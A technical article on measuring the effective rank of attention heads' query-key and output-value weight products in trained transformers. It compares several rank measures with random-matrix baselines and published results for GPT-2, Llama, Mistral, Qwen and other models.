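# Effective rank of query-key and output-value products in trained transformers

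## How an attention head factors into two low-rank products

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, contains many attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Each head acts through two matrices. The query-key product determines how strongly the head links each pair of positions, and the output-value product determines what information passes between them. Both matrices have hundreds or thousands of rows and columns, but the way a head builds them limits their rank, the number of independent directions along which a matrix can act. Their rank can be no higher than the head dimension, often 64 or 128. The effective rank of the products measures how much of this maximum rank a trained head uses. This matters for shrinking models, because unused directions still take up memory and computation, and for understanding them,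 because a matrix with three strong directions is far easier to examine than one with sixty.

### The two matrices

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vectors the residual stream and treats them as a channel between layers. The stream's width, $d_{model}$, is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, each with a head dimension $d_h$ of 64.

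A head holds four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, have $d_h$ rows and $d_{model}$ columns, and they turn the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

In GPT-2 small, each of these steps reduces 768 numbers to 64. For position $i$ and each position $j \le i$, the head then takes the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$ to get the attention logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits for position $i$ and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors. Its fourth matrix, $W_O$, has $d_{model}$ rows and $d_h$ columns. It maps the average back to $d_{model}$ dimensions, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at position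 $i$.

Elhage and colleagues rewrote all this without the intermediate vectors. Substituting the definitions into the logit gives

$$\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and doing the same for the head's output at position $i$ gives

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The query-key product is $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the output-value product is $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Both are $d_{model} \times d_{model}$, or 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small. Textbooks usually describe stacking the averages from all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head, applying each block to its head's average, and adding the results gives the same output.

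This rewriting separates where a head attends from what it moves. If we record the attention weights $A_{ij}$ in one run of the model and freeze them in a second, $W_{QK}$ has no effect on the second run. The head's output is then a linear function of the residual vectors that enter it, with $W_{OV}$ as the only matrix involved. The products are meant for analysis, and Elhage and colleagues call running a model with them written out "horribly inefficient". In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ has 589,824 entries, while its two factors have 98,304 in total.

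### Why the rank stops at the head dimension

To compute $W_{QK}x_j$ for a residual vector $x_j$, $W_K$ first reduces $x_j$ to 64 numbers, and $W_Q^\top$ then uses those numbers to combine its own 64 columns. The result is always a mixture of the same 64 columns, so the possible results fill at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, which means $W_{QK}$ has rank at most 64. $W_{OV}$ passes through a 64-number bottleneck in the same way. At least 704 dimensions of the residual stream therefore have no effect on the key side of any one head, so two tokens whose residual vectors differ only along those dimensions get identical logits.

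In *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna describe an attention layer using only the two merged matrices for each head. All that remains of the separate queries, keys and values is a limit on the rank of these matrices, so they call the head dimension the rank. The two products can have different limits, but standard designs give them the same one. Designers also usually set $d_h$ to $d_{model}$ divided by the number of heads (for example, 768 / 12 = 64), which keeps the layer at $4 d_{model}^2$ weights however many heads it has. Under this rule, adding heads without changing $d_{model}$ lowers the rank limit of every head. Models have become far wider over the years while the head dimension has stayed around 100, a practice that Amsel and colleagues question.

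### Singular values and singular directions

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $u_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each piece $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ is a singular direction. It multiplies the input's component along $v_k$ by the singular value $\sigma_k$ and outputs $u_k$ scaled by the result. The list of singular values is the spectrum, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank.

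A toy head with a residual stream of width 3 and a head dimension of 2 shows the arithmetic. Let

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $W_{QK}$ are $3\sqrt5 \approx 6.71$, $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and 0. The zero has to be there, because the head dimension is 2. The directions are

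$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(1, 3, 0), \quad v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(3, -1, 0), \quad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1, 0).$$

For the residual vectors $x_i = (1, 1, 9)$ on the query side and $x_j = (1, 0, 2)$ on the key side, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ is 7. In the decomposition, the first singular direction contributes 6 of this and the second contributes 1. The third coordinates, 9 and 2, do not affect the result.

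In a query-key product, each singular direction pairs a feature of the attending token ($u_k$) with a feature of the attended token ($v_k$), and the singular value scales the pairing's contribution to the logit. In an output-value product, $v_k$ is the direction the head reads from the attended token, and $u_k$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream in response.

Analysts decompose the product because its factors are partly arbitrary. For any invertible $d_h$ by $d_h$ matrix $S$, replacing $W_K$ by $S W_K$ and $W_Q$ by $(S^{-1})^\top W_Q$ leaves every logit unchanged, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be changed in a similar way without affecting the head's output. In the toy head, for instance, doubling the first row of $W_K$ and halving the first row of $W_Q$ changes the singular values of $W_K$ from 1 and 1 to 2 and 1, and those of $W_Q$ from 6.71 and 2.24 to 5.42 and 1.38, but $W_{QK}$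 stays the same.

The small matrix $W_K W_Q^\top$, only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_{QK}$ but generally different singular values, so its singular values can't be substituted for those of $W_{QK}$. With the rebalanced toy factors, both matrices have the eigenvalues 3 and 5, but the small one has singular values of 5.54 and 2.71. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a diagram in their paper for a bug of this kind, in a measure of how strongly heads in successive layers feed one another. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, instead uses a QR factorization of the weight matrices, which keeps the computation small and gives the correct singular values.

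The formulas above omit two features of real heads. Many heads add bias vectors, which an analyst can absorb into the weights by giving the residual stream an extra coordinate fixed at one. Most models also normalize each residual vector before it enters the head. In GPT-2, this step subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. An analyst can fold everything except the division into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Neither adjustment raises the rank above $d_h$, but folding changes the singular values, so two people can get somewhat different spectra from the same head if only one of them folds in the learned weights.

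### Rotary positions and shared keys

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so $W_{QK}$ acts on word order as it does on any other information, and a single matrix describes the whole interaction. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary position embeddings, which *RoFormer* (Su et al., 2021) introduced. This method groups the $d_h$ coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $m$, it rotates pair $r$ by the angle $m\theta_r$, where $r$ runs from 0 to $d_h/2 - 1$ and $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d_h}$ in the original version.

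When the head takes the dot product of a query at position $s$ with a key at position $t$, the two rotations merge into one, because turning back by $s\theta_r$ and forward by $t\theta_r$ is the same as turning by $(t-s)\theta_r$. Each rotated vector depends on its absolute position, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) puts it, but the dot product depends only on the offset $D = t - s$. The logit becomes

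$$\frac{x_s^\top\, W_Q^\top R_D W_K\, x_t}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $R_D$ is the $d_h$ by $d_h$ matrix that holds all the pairwise rotations. So a rotary head has a whole family of query-key products, one for each token distance. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, who store the weights the other way round and write the family as $W_Q R_D W_K^\top$, point out that the usual $W_{QK}$ is its $D = 0$ member. Taken literally, that is the matrix for a token attending to itself.

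With rotary position embeddings, how well the query-key product at distance zero approximates the products at other distances depends on the pair of dimensions. For $d_h = 128$, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. At a distance of three tokens it has turned almost half a circle, so its contribution to the logit is close to the negative of its value at distance zero. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to turn a full circle and barely turns within a page of text.

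Rotation preserves the rank limit because $R_D$ is invertible and sits between the two factors. Every member of the family therefore has rank at most $d_h$ and responds to the same input directions, as Sanyal and colleagues show. The singular values can change, though. Inserting a quarter turn between the original toy factors leaves them at 6.71 and 2.24, but inserting it between the rebalanced factors, whose $W_{QK}$ is identical, gives 10.20 and 1.47. Rotation thus removes most of the freedom to change basis, leaving only rotation and rescaling within each pair, and two heads with the same $W_{QK}$ can behave differently when $D \neq 0$. For this reason, Sanyal and colleagues call the $D = 0$ matrix a proxy. Lee also takes weight spectra from the unrotated matrices and applies the rotation only when measuring logits on text. The value vectors are never rotated, so this caveat does not apply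 to $W_{OV}$.

Grouped-query attention complicates the counting of heads because several query heads share one key-value head. This sharing saves memory during text generation, when the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) places grouped-query attention between standard attention, where every head has its own keys and values, and multi-query attention, where all the heads in a layer share one set.

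Each query head still has its own $W_Q$ and its own block of $W_O$, so it has its own two products, each with rank at most $d_h$. But the products within a group overlap. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each $W_K$ and each $W_V$. All four query-key products depend on the same 128 dimensions of the attended token, and all four output-value products depend on another shared set of 128. Lee's sample includes 1,024 heads from this model, but they share only 256 key matrices, so their spectra are not independent observations.

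### Exact rank and effective rank

The exact rank of a trained product is almost always $d_h$, so it is of little use for comparing heads. In GPT-2 small, a product has rank exactly 64 if both of its factors have rank 64, and random starting weights satisfy that condition with probability one. To lower the rank, training would have to push one of the 64 nonzero singular values to exactly zero. A product whose smallest nonzero singular value is a millionth of its largest has the same exact rank as one with 64 equal singular values.

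Effective rank is the general name for measures that distinguish such heads by how many singular directions carry most of a matrix's strength. These measures can disagree even on a tiny matrix. The toy $W_{QK}$ has an exact rank of 2. Its first direction accounts for 90 percent of the sum of the squared singular values (45 out of 50), but only 75 percent of the sum of the singular values themselves. With a threshold of 90 percent, the effective rank is one by the first measure and two by the second.

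## Ways to count effective rank, and what a random matrix scores

The "effective rank" of an attention head can mean any of several numbers. Lee uses the term for the number of singular directions needed to reach a stated share of the total, while others use it for a quantity computed from an entropy. All the measures are computed from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{d_h}$, the only ones that the head dimension $d_h$ allows to be nonzero.

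### Threshold ranks

A threshold rank is the fewest singular directions, counted from the strongest down, that reach a chosen share of the total. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, take the total over squared singular values:

$$E(r) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k^2}, \qquad r^*(\tau) = \min\{r : E(r) \ge \tau\}.$$

If a matrix acts on random vectors that point in every direction equally often, the sum of its squared singular values is proportional to the average squared length of the output. So $r^*(0.9)$ is the number of directions needed to preserve 90 percent of that average squared length. Residual vectors from real text favor some directions over others, so the share preserved for them can be quite different.

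The choice of cutoff $\tau$ changes the effective rank a lot. Lee's median for the query-key products of GPT-2 small rises from 40 at 80 percent to 61 at 99 percent. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses 99 percent instead of counting nonzero singular values, because numerical noise distorts that count.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, use plain singular values instead of squares. Their "pseudo rank" is the smallest $k$ for which

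$$\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k \ \ge\ 0.95\,(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_n),$$

and they report it as the fraction $k/n$. The plain sum suits their subject, since their theory connects weight decay to exactly that sum. But it gives weak directions far more weight. A direction one tenth as strong as the top one adds a tenth as much to the plain sum and only a hundredth as much to the sum of squares.

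With a cutoff of 90 or 95 percent, the effective rank is below 64 even when all 64 singular values are equal. It takes 58 of them to reach 90 percent of the total and 61 to reach 95 percent, whether or not they are squared first.

### Measures without a cutoff

In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that uses the whole spectrum. They worked on signal-processing problems in which one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Exact rank is a whole number that changes in jumps, so standard numerical methods can't minimize it, and they wanted a continuous replacement. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives weights $p_k$ that add up to one, and then exponentiate the Shannon entropy of the weights:

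$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If a matrix has $k$ equal singular values and the rest are zero, its effective rank is $k$. Otherwise, the effective rank is between 1 and the exact rank. Rescaling, transposing or rotating the matrix doesn't change its effective rank. Roy and Vetterli note that these properties also hold if one normalizes the singular values differently.

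A draft blog post, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, computes the weights from squared singular values and reports the entropy without exponentiating it. For GPT-2 small, that entropy ranges from 0 to $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$, so it has to be exponentiated to put it on the same 1-to-64 scale as effective rank.

The participation ratio and the stable rank use only powers of the singular values:

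$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Stable rank takes the least computation of these measures. As the blog post *Matrix Effective Rank* points out, it requires only the largest singular value, because its numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries. But stable rank does not show how the remaining strength is distributed among the other singular values. A head with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1 has the same stable rank as a head with only two nonzero singular values, 10 and 7.94.

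Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on effective dimensionality for psychologists, describes such scores as an equivalent number of dimensions with equal variance, and that is the right way to read them here too. A participation ratio of 20 means that the spectrum is about as concentrated as one with 20 equal singular values. It doesn't mean that only 20 of the 64 directions matter.

The measures without a cutoff are closely related. If the weights are the shares of squared singular values, $p_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, all of them except Roy and Vetterli's original version are cases of one formula:

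$$N_q = \Big(\sum_k p_k^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the exact rank, $q = 2$ gives the participation ratio, the limit $q \to 1$ gives the exponentiated entropy, and the limit $q \to \infty$ gives the stable rank. Raising $q$ puts more emphasis on the strongest directions and never raises the score. So for any matrix, the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the exponentiated entropy over squared singular values. Roy and Vetterli's version, which uses plain singular values, is at least as high as that. A paper that reports stable rank will therefore tend to describe heads as lower-rank than one that reports entropy, even for the same model.

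### One head, six scores

If a head has $d_h = 64$, one singular value of 10, and 63 singular values of 1, its singular values sum to $10 + 63 = 73$ and their squares sum to $100 + 63 = 163$.

- The stable rank is $163 / 100 = 1.63$.
- The participation ratio is $163^2 / (10{,}000 + 63) \approx 2.64$.
- For the 90 percent threshold over squares, the target is $0.9 \times 163 = 146.7$. The top direction supplies 100, so 47 more directions have to supply the rest, for a total of 48.
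- For the entropy measure over plain singular values, the top weight is $10/73$ and the others are $1/73$. The entropy is 3.975, and its exponential is about 53.
- For the 95 percent threshold over plain singular values, the target is $0.95 \times 73 = 69.35$, which takes the top direction and 60 others, or 61.

The table also includes the entropy measure computed from squared singular values. For comparison, it lists a head whose singular values are all equal and a random head with the dimensions of GPT-2 small. The random head's scores follow from the random-matrix calculation below.

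| Measure | One value of 10, 63 of 1 | Random head | 64 equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.6 | 31 | 64 |
| Participation ratio | 2.6 | 55 | 64 |
| Entropy, over squares | 9.7 | 59 | 64 |
| 90% threshold, over squares | 48 | 52 | 58 |
| Entropy, over plain values | 53 | 63 | 64 |
| 95% threshold, over plain values | 61 | 60 | 61 |

One could truthfully report this head as having rank 2 or nearly full rank. In the bottom row, the most extreme case, one direction is ten times stronger than any other, yet the 95 percent threshold rank is the same as for a flat spectrum and slightly higher than for a random head.

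Threshold ranks can also change abruptly. If the large singular value grows from 10 to 24 while the other 63 stay at 1, the 90 percent threshold rank computed on squared singular values drops from 48 to 1, because the top direction alone now accounts for 90 percent of the sum of squares. Stable rank only moves from 1.6 to 1.1. I wouldn't call either behavior a defect, but small and large differences in threshold rank between two heads can reflect equally modest differences in their spectra.

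The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) applied two measures to the attention weights that GPT-2 computes on texts of 1,024 tokens, and to synthetic attention weights built from the singular values of the logits. The real matrices were far more concentrated than the synthetic ones by median stable rank (1.18 against 27.51), but far less concentrated by the entropy measure (314 against 95). These are token-by-token matrices, not weight products, but the measures are calculated the same way for both. One dominant singular value above a long tail of small ones gives a low stable rank and a high entropy.

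Weight products show a milder version of this. *SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) reports that query-key products have a median stable rank of 27.7 out of 128 and a median 99 percent threshold rank of 106.

### What a random head scores

Even a head that has learned nothing has unequal singular values, so Zhang's two numbers can be called low or high only relative to a baseline. The random baseline is the same measure's value for the product of two random Gaussian matrices with the same dimensions as the head's factors.

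For a single Gaussian matrix, the answer is a classical result, the Marchenko-Pastur law. Let $c = d_h / d_{model}$, and scale the squared singular values $\lambda = \sigma^2$ so that their average is 1. As the matrix grows with $c$ fixed, the distribution of $\lambda$ approaches the density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi c \lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{c})^2.$$

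For a random square matrix, $c = 1$ and the squared singular values range from 0 to 4. *Spectral Densities of Singular Values of Products of Gaussian and Truncated Unitary* (2015) starts from this case. The factors of an attention head are much wider than they are tall, so their spectra are more even. In GPT-2 small, $c = 64/768 = 1/12$, and the squared singular values of one random factor range from 0.51 to 1.66.

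Each of a head's products has two random factors. Its spectrum is wider than that of a single factor because each factor stretches some directions more than others, and these effects combine. The variance of $\lambda$ is $c$ for one factor and $2c$ for the product, or 1/12 and 1/6 in GPT-2 small.

Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived an equation for products of any number of Gaussian matrices of any shape. For the dimensions of an attention head, and with the nonzero $\lambda$ again scaled to an average of 1, it reduces to

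$$x = \frac{(1+m)(1+cm)^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the average of $\lambda/(x-\lambda)$ over the nonzero squared singular values. Expanding this for large $x$ gives an average $\lambda^2$ of $1 + 2c$, and hence

$$\text{PR}_{\text{random}} = \frac{d_h}{1 + 2 d_h / d_{model}}.$$

That is about 55 for GPT-2 small. The ends of the spectrum are where $x$ stops changing with $m$, which happens when $2cm^2 + cm - 1 = 0$. With $c = 1/12$, the two solutions put the ends at 0.38 and 2.04. Dividing 64 by 2.04 gives a stable rank of about 31 for the random matrix.

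An analyst who applies the single-matrix law to a product could mistake randomness for learned structure. In a purely random head of GPT-2 small's shape, about five of the 64 squared singular values lie above 1.66, the upper end for a single factor. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* simulated random products with these dimensions and found the same excess.

The random baseline changes how to interpret some published scores. Lee called the query-key spectra of five models flat without computing this baseline. Lee's median 90 percent threshold rank for GPT-2 small is 49, while a random head scores about 52 and a head with a flat spectrum scores 58. Zhang's main test model is Llama 3.1 8B ($d_h = 128$, $d_{model} = 4096$). A random head with those dimensions has a stable rank of about 81 and a 99 percent threshold rank of about 126. Zhang's median stable rank is 27.7,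 about a third of its random baseline, and the median threshold rank is 106, which is 84 percent of its own.

The baseline also depends on the model's shape. A random head's participation ratio is 86 percent of $d_h$ in GPT-2 small and 94 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, so a trained head at 86 percent would match the baseline in GPT-2 small but could indicate concentration in Llama 3.1 8B.

These formulas describe the limit of large matrices. A head with 64 singular values deviates from them slightly, and its largest singular value is usually a little below the predicted maximum. One can avoid this problem by drawing two Gaussian matrices of the right shape, computing the score of their product, and repeating this a few hundred times. The variance of the entries doesn't matter, since none of these measures depends on overall scale.

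Gaussian entries are probably not essential either. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Singular Values of Products of Large Rectangular Random Matrices* (Alexeev, Götze and Tikhomirov, 2010) proves a similar limit for independent entries with zero mean and equal variance, subject to a condition that rules out extreme outliers. The theorem requires the smallest dimension to come first, whereas in a head's products it is in the middle, so the theorem supports the baseline but does not strictly cover it.

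A head that has learned something can still score near the baseline, because every measure here uses only the singular values and ignores the singular directions. Training could rotate all 64 directions toward meaningful features without changing how uneven the singular values are, and every measure would stay the same.

### Computing the spectrum

Running a singular value decomposition on the full $d_{model}$ by $d_{model}$ product is wasteful. The QR factorization, which Lee uses, writes a tall matrix as a matrix with orthonormal columns times a small square one. Applied to both factors of the query-key product, it gives

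$$W_Q^\top = U_1 R_1, \qquad W_K^\top = U_2 R_2, \qquad W_{QK} = U_1 (R_1 R_2^\top) U_2^\top.$$

Multiplying by $U_1$ and $U_2^\top$ does not change the nonzero singular values, so the $d_h$ by $d_h$ matrix $R_1 R_2^\top$ has exactly the ones we want. In the toy head from the previous section, $R_2$ is the identity and

$$R_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 6.71 and 2.24, as before. The output-value product works the same way, with $W_O$ in place of $W_Q^\top$ and $W_V^\top$ in place of $W_K^\top$. The cost of a decomposition grows with the cube of the matrix's side, so for GPT-2 small the 768 by 768 version takes roughly 1,700 times as much arithmetic as the 64 by 64 one.

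Scores for the separate factors can't replace scores for the product. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applies the entropy measure to individual weight matrices of GPT-2 small's heads, which validly describes those matrices. But rebalancing the toy factors lowers the participation ratio of $W_K$ from 2 to 1.47 without changing the head's behavior.

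The analyst then has to decide what to fold into the weights. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides each residual vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. With the gains folded in, the query-key product becomes

$$\text{diag}(\gamma)\, W_{QK}\, \text{diag}(\gamma).$$

The normalization gains act on both sides of the query-key product, but only on the input side of the output-value product. Their effect can be large. If the toy head's gains are 1 and 2 on its first two coordinates, the singular values change from 6.71 and 2.24 to 21.57 and 2.78, and the participation ratio falls from 1.22 to 1.03. Qasim and colleagues leave the normalization out of their query-key product for clarity, so their ranks describe the raw weights. Either choice is defensible if the paper states it, but including the gains is closer to what the model computes.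 If the gains are included, the random baseline needs the same ones, because unequal gains make even a random product's spectrum more concentrated.

Query and key biases need similar care when an analyst absorbs them into the query-key product through an extra coordinate fixed at one. In a model without rotary positions, the key bias adds the same amount to every logit in a row, and the softmax cancels it. The product can therefore have a strong singular direction that partly reflects a term with no effect on attention. Setting the key bias to zero before forming the product removes that term.

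Numerical precision matters mostly for the smallest singular values. A decomposition of the full GPT-2 small product returns 768 singular values, of which 704 should be zero but come out as tiny nonzero numbers because of rounding. Counting the nonzero values would give a rank far above 64. The projection-kernel paper notes that NumPy's rank function avoids this by treating everything below a tolerance as zero. Lee runs every decomposition in 64-bit arithmetic.

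The 704 zeros can make plots misleading even when the software handles them correctly. They produce a sharp drop after position 64 on a plot of singular values in descending order, and a tall spike at zero in a histogram. Both follow from the head dimension alone and would appear for random weights too, so a plot of what training did should stop at position $d_h$. Reporting rank as a fraction can also mislead. A threshold rank of 61 is 95 percent of 64 but only 8 percent of 768, so readers can't tell a nearly full-rank head from a strongly low-rank one unless the paper gives the denominator.

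## Singular value spectra computed from the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the singular values of its heads without running the model on text. Most published spectra computed this way are for query-key products. In GPT-2 small, the effective rank of the typical query-key product is close to the random baseline. In newer models it is below the baseline, by about a third to about two thirds depending on the estimate.

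### Query-key products in five models

Lee computed the spectrum of $W_{QK}$ for every head in five language models from four families: 144 heads in GPT-2 small, 512 in Llama 3.2 1B, 672 in Llama 3.2 3B, 576 in Qwen2.5 3B and 1,024 in Mistral-7B, for a total of 2,928. Each model's count matches its architecture. The figure in the paper's abstract, 5,888 key-value heads, matches neither this total nor the number of distinct key matrices, which is only 824 because query heads share keys in every model except GPT-2.

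The table gives Lee's medians for the 90 percent threshold rank, computed over squared singular values, and for the strongest direction's share of the sum of squares. The "random head" columns come from applying the previous section's equation for random products to each model's width.

| Model | Head dimension | 90% threshold rank | Random head | Top direction's share | Random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
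| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 52 | 5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 38 | 55 | 6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 75 | 108 | 4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 128 | 70 | 105 | 4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 109 | 4% | 1.2% |

Lee describes all five spectra as flat, which fits GPT-2 small better than the other four models. GPT-2 small's median is 94 percent of the random baseline, while the other medians are only 61 to 69 percent. In Lee's median Mistral-7B head, the strongest 20 directions hold 47 percent of the sum of squared singular values, compared with about 22 percent in a random head of the same shape. The median head reaches 99 percent of the sum with 102 of its 128 directions, while a random head needs about 126.

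In the median Mistral head, the weakest 62 directions are 48 percent of the total but hold at most 10 percent of the squared strength. This matters for an argument by Lee that relies on the spectrum being flat. If every direction were equally strong, dropping some would lose a proportional share of the head's capacity, and no fixed low-rank projection could replace the full product. The spectrum doesn't show whether a model can do without the 10 percent held by the weakest directions.

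Lee's conclusion does hold in a weaker form, since the median head in these models has far more than a handful of important directions. Its ten largest singular values account for 25 to 42 percent of the sum of squares, depending on the model, and the number of directions needed to reach 90 percent is always more than half the head dimension. The two Llama models also suggest that heads use more directions when the head dimension is larger. The 3B model's head dimension is twice the 1B model's, and in both models the median head needs 59 percent of the head dimension to reach 90 percent.

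Llama 3.1 8B has the same width and head dimension as Mistral-7B, so Zhang's medians for it can be used to check Lee's Mistral results. Zhang's 99 percent threshold rank of 106 is close to the 102 in Lee's sample. Zhang's stable rank of 27.7 implies a 3.6 percent share for the top direction, which is consistent with Lee's rounded 4 percent.

### Outlier heads and the trend with model size

The draft post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* plots the query-key spectra of individual GPT-2 heads and compares them with simulated random products. This makes it more informative about unusual heads than a median.

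The post contrasts two heads, numbering layers and heads from zero. The spectrum of head 6 in layer 7 closely follows the random distribution, with a slight excess at the upper end. Head 0 in layer 1 has about four squared singular values well above the rest. The post's text and figure caption match the colors to the heads differently. The caption is more plausible because plots of the whole model show the largest singular values in the earliest layers.

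Heads in the same layer can also differ a lot. In layer 0, some of the 12 heads have a compact spectrum close to that of a random head, and others have one or two dominant directions. In a few heads, the spectrum is so broad that the smallest singular values approach zero, while those of a random head would stay clearly above it. Across the model, though, most heads have a participation ratio near the random value.

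These outliers are compatible with Lee's flat median. If 20 of GPT-2's 144 heads had a threshold rank of 1 and the other 124 had a rank of 49, the median would still be 49, although the mean would fall to 42. As many as 71 heads could have a rank of 1 without changing the median.

The choice of measure can also hide outliers. The example head from the previous section, with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, has a 90 percent threshold rank of 48, one below Lee's GPT-2 median. Yet its top direction holds 61 percent of the sum of squared singular values. The typical GPT-2 head is clearly different, since the median share in Lee's data is 5 percent. Counting the heads that resemble the example would require the full distribution of these shares.

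The post is marked as work in progress, and some of its details need checking. It places a change in one trend near layer 18, but GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so the figure may show a larger version of GPT-2. It also reports a condition number of about 4 for most heads, defined as the largest squared singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. That would make trained heads more even than random ones, whose ratio is about 5.4, and it conflicts with Lee's medians. In a head that matches those medians, the top direction holds 5 percent of the squared total and the weakest three together hold at most 1 percent, so the ratio is at least 15. The post may have used plain singular values instead of squared ones, since the square root of 15 is about 3.9.

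The post then extends the comparison to Llama, Mistral and the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It averages the participation ratio over the heads in each layer and divides by the head dimension. The result is close to the random prediction for the small Pythia models, as it is for GPT-2, and systematically lower for the larger models.

Correcting for the random baseline strengthens this trend, because the measured ratio falls with model size while the baseline rises. In the smallest Pythia model, with a width of 512 and a head dimension of 64, a random head of the same shape has a participation ratio of 80 percent of the head dimension. In the largest, with a width of 5,120 and a head dimension of 128, the baseline is 95 percent.

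Typical weight size differs by a factor of 5 to 10 between the Llama and Mistral models, which the post attributes to their normalization conventions. This difference can't explain the trend, because the participation ratio doesn't depend on overall scale. The post also finds no strong relationship between the typical size of a head's weights and the entropy of its spectrum.

Some of the larger models, including GPT-2 medium and certain Pythia models, have condition numbers orders of magnitude higher than GPT-2 small's, reaching the millions in the most extreme cases. If these are ratios of squared singular values, the weakest direction in those cases is less than a thousandth as strong as the strongest. Such weak directions have almost no effect on the head unless the residual vectors are very large along them. The post leaves open whether these directions are rounding artifacts or ones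 the head has effectively stopped using.

The post interprets the lower participation ratios as a sign that heads in larger models are more specialized, but it doesn't test this hypothesis about what the heads do.

### Lower ranks in three other models

Qasim and colleagues found much lower ranks than Lee did using the same measure. Their mean 90 percent threshold rank for the query-key product is 21.2 out of 64 in SmolLM2-135M, 20.0 out of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 70.2 out of 256 in Gemma 3 4B. These means are 27 to 33 percent of the head dimension, compared with 52 to 77 percent in Lee's five models. Random heads of the same shapes would have ranks of about 50, 52 and 201, so the three means are 35 to 42 percent of their random baselines.

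Gemma's median threshold rank is also about 70, so its typical head has a low threshold rank. The gap therefore doesn't come from comparing means with medians, as it could if a few very steep heads had pulled Gemma's mean down.

Weight compression is also an unlikely cause. Qasim and colleagues used versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma that store each weight in 4 bits. The rounding errors behave roughly like random noise spread over all directions, so they should raise the threshold rank if they change it at all. The result for SmolLM2-135M, which was uncompressed, is similar.

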